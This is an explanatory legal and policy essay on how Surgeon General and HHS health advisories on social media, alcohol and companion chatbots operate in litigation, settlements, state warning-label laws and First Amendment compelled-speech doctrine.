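Haidt and Rausch also set a standard of proof that doesn't fit their view of the two possible errors. They ask readers to judge as a civil jury would, on whether the platforms are probably unsafe, which means p must exceed one half. They explain that this standard suits cases where neither error is much worse than the other. But they also hold that wrongly calling social media safe would be catastrophic, while wrongly calling it unsafe would do little harm. If so, the rule sets the threshold much lower than one half. In the table, it is 10% when a false alarm does as much harm as 100 cases, and 40% when it does as much harm as 400.

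At the launch of the 2026 advisory, Haridopolos said that history would also judge officials "by the inaction we allowed" (Kuntz, 2026, *The New Plan to Protect Youth Online*). That remark considers only the harm of failing to act, but a warning can also cause harm. Former smokers who heeded CDC's broad 2019 warning about vaping, for example, might have gone back to cigarettes.

Officials can apply the rule to each recommendation separately, which for screens would probably settle more than another review would. Keeping phones out of the bedroom at night is a small burden for a family, so even skeptics should accept it. Advice to leave a platform altogether needs better evidence, because an isolated teenager could lose a good deal by following it.

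In the last row of the table, hardly anyone acts on the warning, so it achieves almost nothing even if the harm is real, and the office still risks its credibility.

### Which advisories survive a change of government?

In June 2024 Murthy issued an advisory that declared gun violence a public health crisis. It called for a ban on assault weapons and large-capacity magazines for civilian use (Kekatos, 2025, *HHS appears to delete Surgeon General gun violence advisory webpage*). By mid-March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, the advisory's webpage was gone. A spokesperson told Axios that HHS had removed it to comply with Trump's executive order on protecting Second Amendment rights, but did not explain how the advisory violated the order (*HHS drops surgeon general's advisory on gun violence*, 2025).

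Weak evidence can't explain the removal of the firearm advisory. Firearms are the leading cause of death for American children and teenagers, and the cause of gunshot deaths is not in doubt. The dispute was over the remedy. The Surgeon General's social media advisory, which rested on much less certain science, was still on the HHS website in 2026.

HHS could delete the gun advisory so easily because it had no legal force. An agency normally has to withdraw a regulation through the same public procedure it used to make it, but it can withdraw an advisory by taking down a web page. The deletion ended the advisory's standing as the government's current advice, but it didn't destroy the text. The Philadelphia Center for Gun Violence Reporting put it back online, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Philly-based organization republishes Surgeon General’s gun violence advisory*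 (2025). HHS also left its own press release up for a time, as Washington Examiner's *HHS webpage declaring gun violence a public health crisis disappears* noted.

Kennedy's department kept Murthy's concern about social media but did not credit him. The 2026 advisory cites 68 references, none of them the 2023 advisory, and HHS presented its work as building on Be Best, a campaign that Melania Trump ran as First Lady. People in both parties worry about children and phones, and Odgers pointed to polls showing bipartisan support for school phone bans. She thought the 2026 advisory might be more of a winning political talking point than a meaningful shift in policy. If she is right, a later administration will have little reason to take it down.

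## What does an advisory do in court?

Lawyers suing a company use an advisory as evidence for things the law already requires them to prove, and the company's lawyers can use the same document against them. HHS could delete the firearm advisory from its website, but an advisory filed as an exhibit stays in the court record even if a later administration rejects it.

### What a plaintiff can prove with it

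Many of the suits over social media and chatbots include a failure-to-warn claim. The plaintiff has to show that the danger was real, that the maker knew or should have known of it at the time, that a reasonable maker would have warned people, and that the missing warning contributed to the injury.

An advisory helps a plaintiff most in proving that the maker knew about a risk, which lawyers call notice. Murthy published his social media advisory on 23 May 2023, so by that June no platform could plausibly tell a jury that it hadn't heard of the alleged risk. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether Murthy was right, because notice concerns only what the company had heard. If the company then changed nothing, the plaintiff can also argue that it knowingly disregarded the risk, which in many states can allow punitive damages. But the argument covers only what the company did after the advisory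 came out.

An advisory is less useful for the rest of the claim. It suggests that a warning was justified and easy to write, since an official wrote one. It doesn't show that a notice from the company would have changed the outcome for this plaintiff, and the defence will ask why parents who ignored a national advisory would have acted on a message in an app. The plaintiff can answer that far more people see a message in the app. In Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), school districts suing the platforms argued more broadly that the companies owed a warning to the districts themselves, as well as to pupils and parents, and that its absence had cost the districts money.

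To prove causation, a plaintiff has to show that the product can cause this kind of harm and that it did so in this person. Nobody can cross-examine an advisory, so lawyers mostly rely on expert witnesses. An expert may cite the advisory if people in their field would reasonably rely on such a document, but still has to explain how the studies support the conclusion.

An advisory can also help jurors decide whether a company behaved reasonably. Under California's standard instruction, jurors weigh what the company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of taking precautions. Advisories often list precautions, so they can show that the company had alternatives available. An advisory does not set the legal standard of care, though, and defendants object when plaintiffs treat official advice as that standard. In *Guthrie v. Ball et al.* (E.D. Tenn.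 2014), the defendant argued that an FDA alert could not define good medical care because the FDA has no power over decisions that the law leaves to doctors.

### The hearsay rule and its exception for public records

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a lawyer offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question the person who made it. The rule doesn't apply when a lawyer offers an advisory only to show that it gave the company notice, but a lawyer who offers it to prove that social media harms children needs an exception.

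Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8), quoted in part in Justia's *Pfeifer v. Thompson et al*, provides a hearsay exception for public records. In civil cases, it covers factual findings from a legally authorized investigation unless the opponent shows that the source or circumstances make them untrustworthy. The Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) that these findings can include opinions and conclusions if they are based on a factual investigation. The rule's official notes suggest that judges consider how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the investigators were, whether they held a hearing and what motives they might have had.

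The 1964 report on smoking would do well on most of these points. An advisory written without a formal systematic review is easier to attack, and its recommendations to Congress are arguably not findings. A judge may also exclude a public record if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence, for instance because jurors might defer to a government seal.

Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these rules in *Laloli v. C.R. Bard* in July 2021. Francis Laloli had sued over a Bard filter, a device that doctors place in a large vein to catch blood clots before they reach the lungs. Laloli asked Tigar to keep the jury from seeing a 2008 call to action in which the Surgeon General linked such clots to at least 100,000 American deaths a year. Tigar refused in his *Order re Motions in Limine*, ruling that the call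 to action was a relevant public record, that the hearsay rule did not exclude it, and that the risk of prejudice did not outweigh its value as evidence.

In *Laloli*, the Surgeon General's document favoured the manufacturer. Under California's risk-benefit test, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the company must show that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. This is easier when the clots its device is meant to stop are more dangerous. Tigar followed a 2018 ruling by another federal judge in earlier Bard litigation. Neither ruling binds other courts, and both concerned a call to action on a well-understood disease, so they only modestly support admitting an advisory on a disputed one.

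Tigar was stricter about guidelines from a professional society of radiologists. Bard could use them only if it showed it had known of them at the time, because they were relevant to whether it had acted reasonably. The same logic should limit a plaintiff who uses an advisory to judge a company's conduct, because a company can't be careless for failing to follow advice that didn't yet exist.

### How the same document helps the defence

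Makers usually have no duty to warn of dangers that everyone knows about. A defendant can argue that a nationally reported advisory made the risk common knowledge, so the plaintiff knew of it or chose to run it. The jury in Rose Cipollone's case blamed her for smoking on similar grounds. The defendant may also argue that the plaintiff's time limit for suing began when the risk was publicized, though many states delay that start for children. These arguments are weaker when the plaintiff is a child, and weaker still if the company was publicly disputing the risk it now calls common knowledge.

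A defendant can also quote an advisory's caveats, and the Office of the Surgeon General included several in its 2023 advisory. In New Mexico's case against Meta, both sides put that advisory into evidence. The *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (New Mexico Courts, 2026) cites both copies for the point, useful to the defence, that mental health depends on many factors, including genes, family, neighbourhood and wider social forces. The judge found that the state had a youth mental health crisis, relying first on New Mexico's own data.

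### How the social media cases reached trial

Thousands of children, parents, school districts and states have sued social media companies. Federal judges combined the federal suits into multidistrict litigation, in which one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, handles the pretrial work for all of them. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees a parallel group of California state cases in Los Angeles. The plaintiffs generally allege that the companies designed their products to keep children using them, knew this was harmful and did not warn anyone. Both groups of cases began in 2022, before Murthy's advisory.

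The companies' main legal defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl has held that it bars claims over harmful posts but not claims that a negligent feature was a substantial factor in an injury. The 2023 advisory is therefore awkward evidence, because Murthy's office warned about harmful content as well as excessive use, and only some of the harm it described could make a company liable.

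In September 2025 the companies asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all 11 of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. They argued that the experts had not separated the effects of features from those of content and had picked studies selectively. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Kuhl drew on two appellate decisions to explain that a California judge screens out clearly invalid reasoning but does not resolve scientific controversies.

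- In *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, an expert linked diesel exhaust to a man's lymphoma although the International Agency for Research on Cancer had not. The appeal court allowed the testimony, because an expert may infer causation from the available studies before an agency has done so.
- In the *Onglyza* cases, an expert linked a diabetes drug to heart failure on the strength of a single trial, whose own researchers thought the result might be a false positive. He had not considered other human studies that found no link, and the appeal court upheld the decision to exclude him.

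Under *Garner*, a company can't defeat an expert's testimony just because the Surgeon General did not find causation. But under *Onglyza*, a plaintiffs' expert who relied on an advisory and ignored conflicting studies would risk exclusion. Kuhl admitted 10 of the 11 experts but did not let them discuss the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

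In the case of K.G.M., a young woman from California, Meta again argued that the core of her case was injury from content, according to Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). Judge Kuhl denied the motion. MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026) reported that before the trial she also allowed testimony about peer bullying, internal data on platform use and treating doctors' opinions about causes.

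The first bellwether, or test trial, in Oakland was to be a suit by the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky. In February 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide it without a trial (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). In March she excluded three opinions by two defence experts, which prevented the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta settled with the district in May, before the trial set for June. The terms are confidential, but the district had first sought over $60 million, according to JURIST's *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children's mental health* (2026).

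### Two verdicts in March 2026

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta after a 2023 undercover investigation in which agents posed online as a 13-year-old girl. The state said Meta had exposed children to sexual exploitation and concealed the dangers. Meta argued that it had already given warnings. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly said harmful content gets past its safeguards, and that it "did not deceive anyone", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026). On 24 March the jury found that Meta had deliberately broken the state's consumer protection law. Quartz reported that the jury imposed the maximum $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in all. Meta said it would appeal.

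The Los Angeles jury in K.G.M.'s case reached its verdict the next day. K.G.M., who was 20, said she had started on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that the apps had worsened her depression. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their platforms and had failed to warn of the danger. They awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility.

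K.G.M. was about 17 when Murthy's advisory came out, so she needed other evidence to show what Instagram's managers knew when she joined at nine and during most of the years when she says the apps harmed her.

A second phase of the New Mexico case went to a judge without a jury in May. HHS released its screen-use advisory that month, days before the trial was due to end, and the state asked the judge to admit it as evidence. Meta's lawyer questioned the timing and asked the judge to make the state hand over any communications with the Surgeon General's office or HHS, to see whether there was "a litigation purpose behind this document". A lawyer for the state answered that the release had surprised him too. Judge Bryan Biedscheid admitted the advisory, according to NOTUS's *Did Meta Just Take a Swing at RFK Jr*.

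Meta raised a recognized objection, since officials who write a report with a lawsuit in mind have a motive to slant it. But Meta apparently only suspected this and had no proof. Judges tend to admit evidence more freely when no jury is present, because they can discount a weak document themselves. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a judge would let a jury see the same advisory.

### The settlement with 47 states

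The attorneys general of most states sued Meta in October 2023, five months after Murthy's advisory. The advisory can't have started their case, because a group of them had announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021. Their own bellwether, brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. A month earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had denied all five of Meta's motions to exclude evidence, including evidence that the company had failed to warn users, according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026).

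Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17 billion over ten years (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The guaranteed amount is $12 billion, and roughly $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish whether its products cause depression.

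The product changes overlap a good deal with what the two advisories had requested.

| What the advisories asked of companies | What Meta agreed to for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Safest settings by default (2023 and 2026) | A two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift |
| Independent safety assessments (2023) | An independent auditor with access to internal data, reporting to the states |
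| Data for researchers (2023) | No researcher access in California's summary of the terms |
| Bedtime and school modes (2026) | The night block, and no notifications by default from 10pm to 7am or in school hours |
| No recommendation algorithms, or a way to opt out (2026) | An option to switch to a feed that isn't personalized |
| No infinite scroll, or a way to opt out (2026) | Nothing |
| A warning before each use (2026) | "Productive pause" prompts to curb excessive use |

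Meta's two-hour limit matches the one HHS suggested three months earlier, but HHS meant all recreational screen time, while Meta's limit applies only to its own apps. The match is also poor evidence that HHS influenced Meta's limit. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports, citing the parties' joint motion, that they had been negotiating for more than two years. The states had also asked for design changes long before HHS did.

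Unlike an advisory, the settlement binds Meta. Its limits are part of a consent judgment, so the states can return to court if Meta breaks them. But the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Outsiders therefore gained little of the access that Murthy's office had asked for.

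New Mexico did not join the settlement, and Torrez said it left out protections the state had already won at trial (Gioino, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). Suits by individuals and school districts continue. In July, Kuhl was still deciding what Snap's expert could say at a second Los Angeles trial (Daily Journal, *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial*, 2026).

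### How much did the companies' own documents do?

When Murthy called for a compulsory warning label in June 2024, lawyers suing the platforms said his call strengthened their claim that the products were defective, according to Daily Journal's *Social media warning labels bolsters defective product claims* (2024). The lawyers had an interest in saying so, and the brief that the school districts filed the following year is a better guide to what they relied on. About 170 of its 217 pages of argument concern the conduct of the four companies, including 12 pages on what Meta knew about harm to users.

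Internal documents had been central from the start. In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked company research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and the states announced their investigation two months later. Court filings made public in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta shelved the research because it disliked the result. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

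These documents did what an advisory could not. They showed that the company's knowledge went back to years before 2023. They also showed what its own staff believed, whereas a company can always say that it read the Surgeon General's advisory and disagreed. And they let the plaintiffs argue that Meta had hidden something, which matters in consumer protection cases such as New Mexico's. The plaintiffs could have proved notice from the documents even if no advisory had existed. The advisory alone would have given them a public document full of caveats, and only for conduct after May 2023.

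James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to the "devastating evidence" emerging in court and a bill pending in California. Meta's motives are not public, and it may have feared the cost of losing more than any single exhibit. The companies' own documents also played a large part in the tobacco and JUUL settlements. The advisories may still have helped indirectly by making the claims seem respectable to attorneys general or jurors, but nobody has measured that.

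### The lawsuits over AI chatbots

Families who sue chatbot makers have had much less official material to cite. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. Her claims included failure to warn. The complaint quoted a 2023 letter from 54 attorneys general telling Congress that they were in "a race against time" to protect children from AI. But the letter was mainly about AI-generated sexual images of children. It could show that officials were worried about AI and children in general, but not that anyone had told Character Technologies that a chatbot companion might contribute to a suicide.

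In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the company had enough notice.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Like the social media plaintiffs, they rely heavily on the company's own records, alleging that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits were filed against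 the company that month. OpenAI's argument resembles Meta's in New Mexico, which did not persuade the jury, but the harms and warnings differ enough that the verdict is a poor guide to how a jury would treat ChatGPT.

HHS published its screen-use advisory after both boys had died, so it can't prove what either company knew before their deaths. A family whose child is harmed after 20 May 2026 could use the advisory to argue that a company had notice of the danger, because it publicly linked companion AI to risks for young people. It would do little to prove causation, since HHS cited so little evidence on chatbots that an expert witness would have to rely almost entirely on other research.

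## Can a recommended warning be made compulsory?

Lawyers can cite an advisory against a company, but usually only after somebody has been hurt. Officials who want every user to see a warning beforehand need a statute or regulation that satisfies the First Amendment, which restricts the government from forcing people or companies to speak. Four states have passed such laws for social media since 2024. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has sued all four.

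### Four state laws on social media

In his June 2024 opinion piece, Murthy asked Congress to require a label stating that social media is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents. More than 40 state attorneys general also called for labels, according to Common Sense Media's *In Major Win for NY Kids and Families*. Senators Katie Britt and John Fetterman introduced a bill to require labels, but federal legislation had stalled by the time New York's governor signed a state law requiring them in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels*, 2025).

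| State | When the warning appears | Wording | Start date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | To under-18s after an hour's use in a day or late at night, then every half-hour | The platform's own, based on research into young people's health | 1 January 2026 | Blocked before it began; Colorado has appealed |
| Minnesota | To users of any age at each sign-in, until they acknowledge it | Based on the state health department's guidelines | 1 July 2026 | Suit pending; state was not enforcing the law in July |
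| California | To under-18s on first use each day, after three hours, then hourly | Fixed by statute; cites the Surgeon General | 1 January 2027 | Suit pending |
| New York | To under-18s on first use each day and after three hours | Approved by the state; cites the Surgeon General | 1 January 2027 | Suit pending since 13 November 2026 |

Murthy's call can't have prompted Colorado's law, because the legislature had passed it a month earlier. His influence on California's law is easier to see. The California Legislature's *AB56* sets the timing of the warnings, and MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* gives the text. Users will read that the Surgeon General has warned that social media "is associated with significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven ...". Both phrases come almost word for word from Murthy's opinion piece. California might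 still have required a label without him, but presumably with different wording.

New York's version is milder. It attributes to the Surgeon General a warning that "excessive use may be associated with" such harms (Pauze, 2026). Users can't skip the message, which lasts 10 seconds when they first open the app and 30 seconds after three hours. Governor Kathy Hochul compared it to "those scary-looking warnings" on cigarette packs (Education Week, 2026).

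In the *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), Minnesota's attorney general compares platforms to cigarette companies, accusing them of assuring the public that their products are safe "despite knowing better". On the day the Minnesota law took effect, MPR News (2026) checked several sites and found no labels. The attorney general said he was not enforcing the law while the suit continued. NetChoice's objections include the law's exemptions for television networks and gaming platforms, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026).

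### The alcohol label that only Congress can change

On 3 January 2025, shortly before he left office, Murthy also issued an advisory on alcohol and cancer, in which he urged Congress to add cancer to the health warning on bottles and cans. The evidence of harm was much stronger than for social media. Alcohol causes at least seven kinds of cancer, and Murthy's office attributed about 100,000 cancer cases and 20,000 cancer deaths a year in the US to drinking. Fewer than half of Americans knew of the link.

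The existing alcohol label grew out of an advisory. In 1981 the Surgeon General advised pregnant women not to drink, and in 1988 Congress ordered producers to print that advice on every container, beginning with the words "According to the Surgeon General". The same label warns about driving and, vaguely, about "health problems". Congress wrote the exact text into the statute, so the Treasury, which supervises alcohol labels, can't add a cancer warning. If the Treasury finds that the science justifies a change, it has to report to Congress. The act also bars states from requiring any other health statement on the container, much as the 1965 act did for cigarettes. California requires a cancer warning where alcohol is sold, but it can't require one on the bottle.

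Congress does not appear to have changed the label since the advisory. Federal dietary guidelines published in January 2026 advised Americans to drink less, but dropped the previous edition's mention of cancer and its daily limits of two drinks for men and one for women. Public opinion moved in the direction Murthy wanted, though most of the change came before the advisory. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought moderate drinking was bad for health rose from 28% in 2018 to 45% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

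Murthy did not get the alcohol label he recommended, despite strong evidence for it, but California adopted something close to his social media label on weaker evidence. One reason is that an old federal law stopped states from acting on alcohol, whereas no federal label prevented them from acting on social media.

### Notices that a chatbot is not human

Chatbot laws have mostly required a simpler message telling users that they are talking to a machine. California and New York adopted theirs in 2025, before HHS mentioned companion chatbots in its screen-use advisory, so the advisory did not influence them.

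New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. They must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

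California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in the same batch of bills as the social media label, which JURIST's *California governor signs law requiring social media to put health warning labels* describes. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI even if no reasonable person would be misled. By default, it must also remind the minor every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which comes closer to a health warning.

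The two California laws differ in who can enforce them. People injured by a breach of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but the social media label law expressly gives nobody a private right to sue. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that are due to take effect in January 2027. Washington's includes hourly reminders for minors.

Several bills in Congress would impose notices nationally. The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. It would also ban companion chatbots for minors, which matters far more than the notice. The CHAT Act would require an hourly reminder. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

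A federal law could also override state notice requirements, as the cigarette and alcohol acts did. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. He also asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but exempt those on child safety, so notices for minors are probably safer from preemption than notices for everyone.

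### What the First Amendment allows

When the government requires a private speaker to deliver a particular message, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the requirement serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would serve that interest, and it usually loses.

The Supreme Court made an exception in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Under the *Zauderer* standard, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, provided that the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. For disclosures in commercial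 speech that fall outside the exception, courts generally apply an intermediate test, which requires the government to show that the disclosure directly advances a substantial interest. Most disputes over warning labels are about whether the exception applies.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court narrowed the exception. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, including abortion. The notice was true, but five justices held that it did not qualify because it concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. They said they were not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". They didn't explain how long a warning must have been considered permissible, which leaves new warnings about new products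 in doubt.

A court can block a compulsory warning for being too large, even if its message is permissible. San Francisco required advertisements for sugary drinks to devote at least 20% of their space to a warning about obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the rule. The city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work as well, so the judges found the larger one unduly burdensome without deciding whether it was factual and uncontroversial.

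The Fifth Circuit decided two cases on mandatory warnings in March 2024, two weeks apart. It rejected a Texas law requiring pornography sites to warn that their content is "proven to harm human brain development" and weakens brain function. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the health effects of pornography were too contentious, and it found that the warnings also failed the intermediate test. But it upheld the FDA's picture warnings for cigarettes, which show diseases such as cancer and cover the top half of the pack. The judges held that an image can be factual, even if it is frightening. They considered a statement controversial if its truth is unsettled or its subject is a live political dispute.

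In January 2025, before the picture warnings on cigarettes had reached American smokers, a federal judge in Texas blocked them, ruling that the FDA had departed from the number of warnings Congress specified. A warning that survives a First Amendment challenge can still be blocked if the agency strays from its statute.

A court may reject a compulsory warning that makes a disputed claim, even if the warning quotes an official body. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit considered California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. California offered a version that reported both views, but the judges still found it controversial and misleading, by two to one. That decision binds the judge who will rule on California's social media label, which attributes its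 message to the Surgeon General.

### Why a judge blocked Colorado's law

Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado decided the first of the four social media cases, *NetChoice v Weiser* (2025), on 6 November 2025. He considered whether a state may require companies that are probably engaged in expressive speech to give minors non-commercial disclosures about health, and concluded that NetChoice was likely to win. *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (Goldman, 2025) explains that the notice didn't qualify for the *Zauderer* standard and that the law failed strict scrutiny.

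According to KUNC's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025), the judge thought that Colorado had less restrictive options, such as offering companies incentives to warn minors voluntarily or warning minors itself. An official advisory is a way for the government to give the warning itself, so it can weaken the case for a compulsory label. A company can argue that the government is already able to deliver the message. The state would then need evidence that people don't see advisories or don't act on them.

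Colorado has appealed to the Tenth Circuit. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting it, so support for labels extends well beyond the four states that require them. Colorado maintains that the notices contain factual, research-based information about the companies' own products, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups replied that the message is "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

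NetChoice also objects to how the warnings appear. In one example quoted by the Denver Gazette, it said a 17-year-old who watches lectures on YouTube for more than an hour would get Colorado's notice like anyone else. In its New York complaint, it contrasts a static label on a product with a warning that repeatedly blocks access to speech. In New York, this seems a better argument than objecting to what the warning says, because the wording is cautious and Murthy's office did warn of mental health risks. An unskippable 30-second screen is harder to defend as a small burden, unless the state can show that a shorter one wouldn't work.

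Courts have been more willing to let states keep children off a site than to let them require warnings on it. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the age checks in the Texas law whose health warnings the Fifth Circuit had blocked. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit found Florida's restrictions on children's social media use likely constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). Although a ban restricts a teenager far more than a warning does, a warning forces the company to speak, and the courts treat this as a separate injury.

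### One chatbot label, clause by clause

Suppose a state required companion chatbots to show minors this invented label after three hours of use: "You are talking to an AI, not a person. You have used this app for three hours today. The Surgeon General has warned that companion chatbots harm young people's mental health. Companion chatbots have not been proven safe for children. Take a break. If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988."

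No court appears to have ruled on such a label, so the last column is a prediction from the cases above.

| Clause | Factual? | Uncontroversial? | Under *Zauderer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are talking to an AI | Yes | Yes | Very likely to survive |
| Three hours today | Yes, if the app measures time correctly | Yes | Likely to survive |
| The Surgeon General has warned | Not as written | No | Likely to fail |
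| Not proven safe | Literally, but it implies danger | No | More likely to fail than survive |
| Take a break | No, it is advice | Mostly | Uncertain |
| Call or text 988 | Yes | Yes | Likely to survive |

The sentence about the Surgeon General is faulty because nobody held the post when the office issued the 2026 advisory, and because the advisory describes risks from companion AI without establishing that it causes harm. A legislature could fix both problems by writing that "the Office of the Surgeon General has identified risks". After the glyphosate ruling, a company could still argue that an accurate quotation misleads users about how much scientists know, especially because HHS cited only one short article.

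The statement that companion chatbots are "not proven safe" for children is easier to defend as science than as a message companies are required to display. Nobody has shown that the chatbots are safe, but most readers would probably take the phrase to mean that they are dangerous, which is disputed. California's social media label uses almost the same words, so the Ninth Circuit may settle this point before any chatbot case does.

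The helpline number is accurate and hardly anyone objects to it, but under *NIFLA* a company could argue that the helpline is someone else's service. A state could answer that people disclose suicidal thoughts to chatbots they use for emotional support, so the number is closely connected to the product.

All of this assumes that *Zauderer* applies. A company would argue that conversations with a chatbot are speech and not advertising, so a court should apply strict scrutiny, as Judge Martínez did. The state would answer that the company is selling a product and the label describes it. Judge Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of the Garcia case, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts. Even under strict scrutiny, a requirement to disclose that the user is talking to an AI would have a good chance of being upheld. In *Riley v. National Federation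 of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached charity, but noted that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. Telling people whom or what they are dealing with prevents a specific deception, and it is difficult to prevent that deception in a less restrictive way.

Courts are most likely to uphold the clauses that warn least about harm. To compel a real health warning, a legislature would need evidence closer to what the FDA has on cigarettes.

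### When a request becomes a threat

Officials can avoid the compelled-speech problem if companies agree to show a notice. Meta accepted "productive pause" prompts in its settlement with the states, so no court had to decide whether a state could have imposed them. Governments may also urge companies to do things, however bluntly, but they may not threaten to punish a company in order to suppress speech, even in a non-binding document.

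In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court looked at how an advisory scheme worked in practice and held that it was unconstitutional censorship. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for the young. It had no power to ban books and described its notices as advice, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books.

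After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, issued guidance letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider how dealing with the National Rifle Association might harm their reputations. The group alleged that she also told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. It found it useful to consider the official's wording and tone, whether she had regulatory power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, and in 2025 the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune from the suit because the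 law had not been clear enough in 2018.

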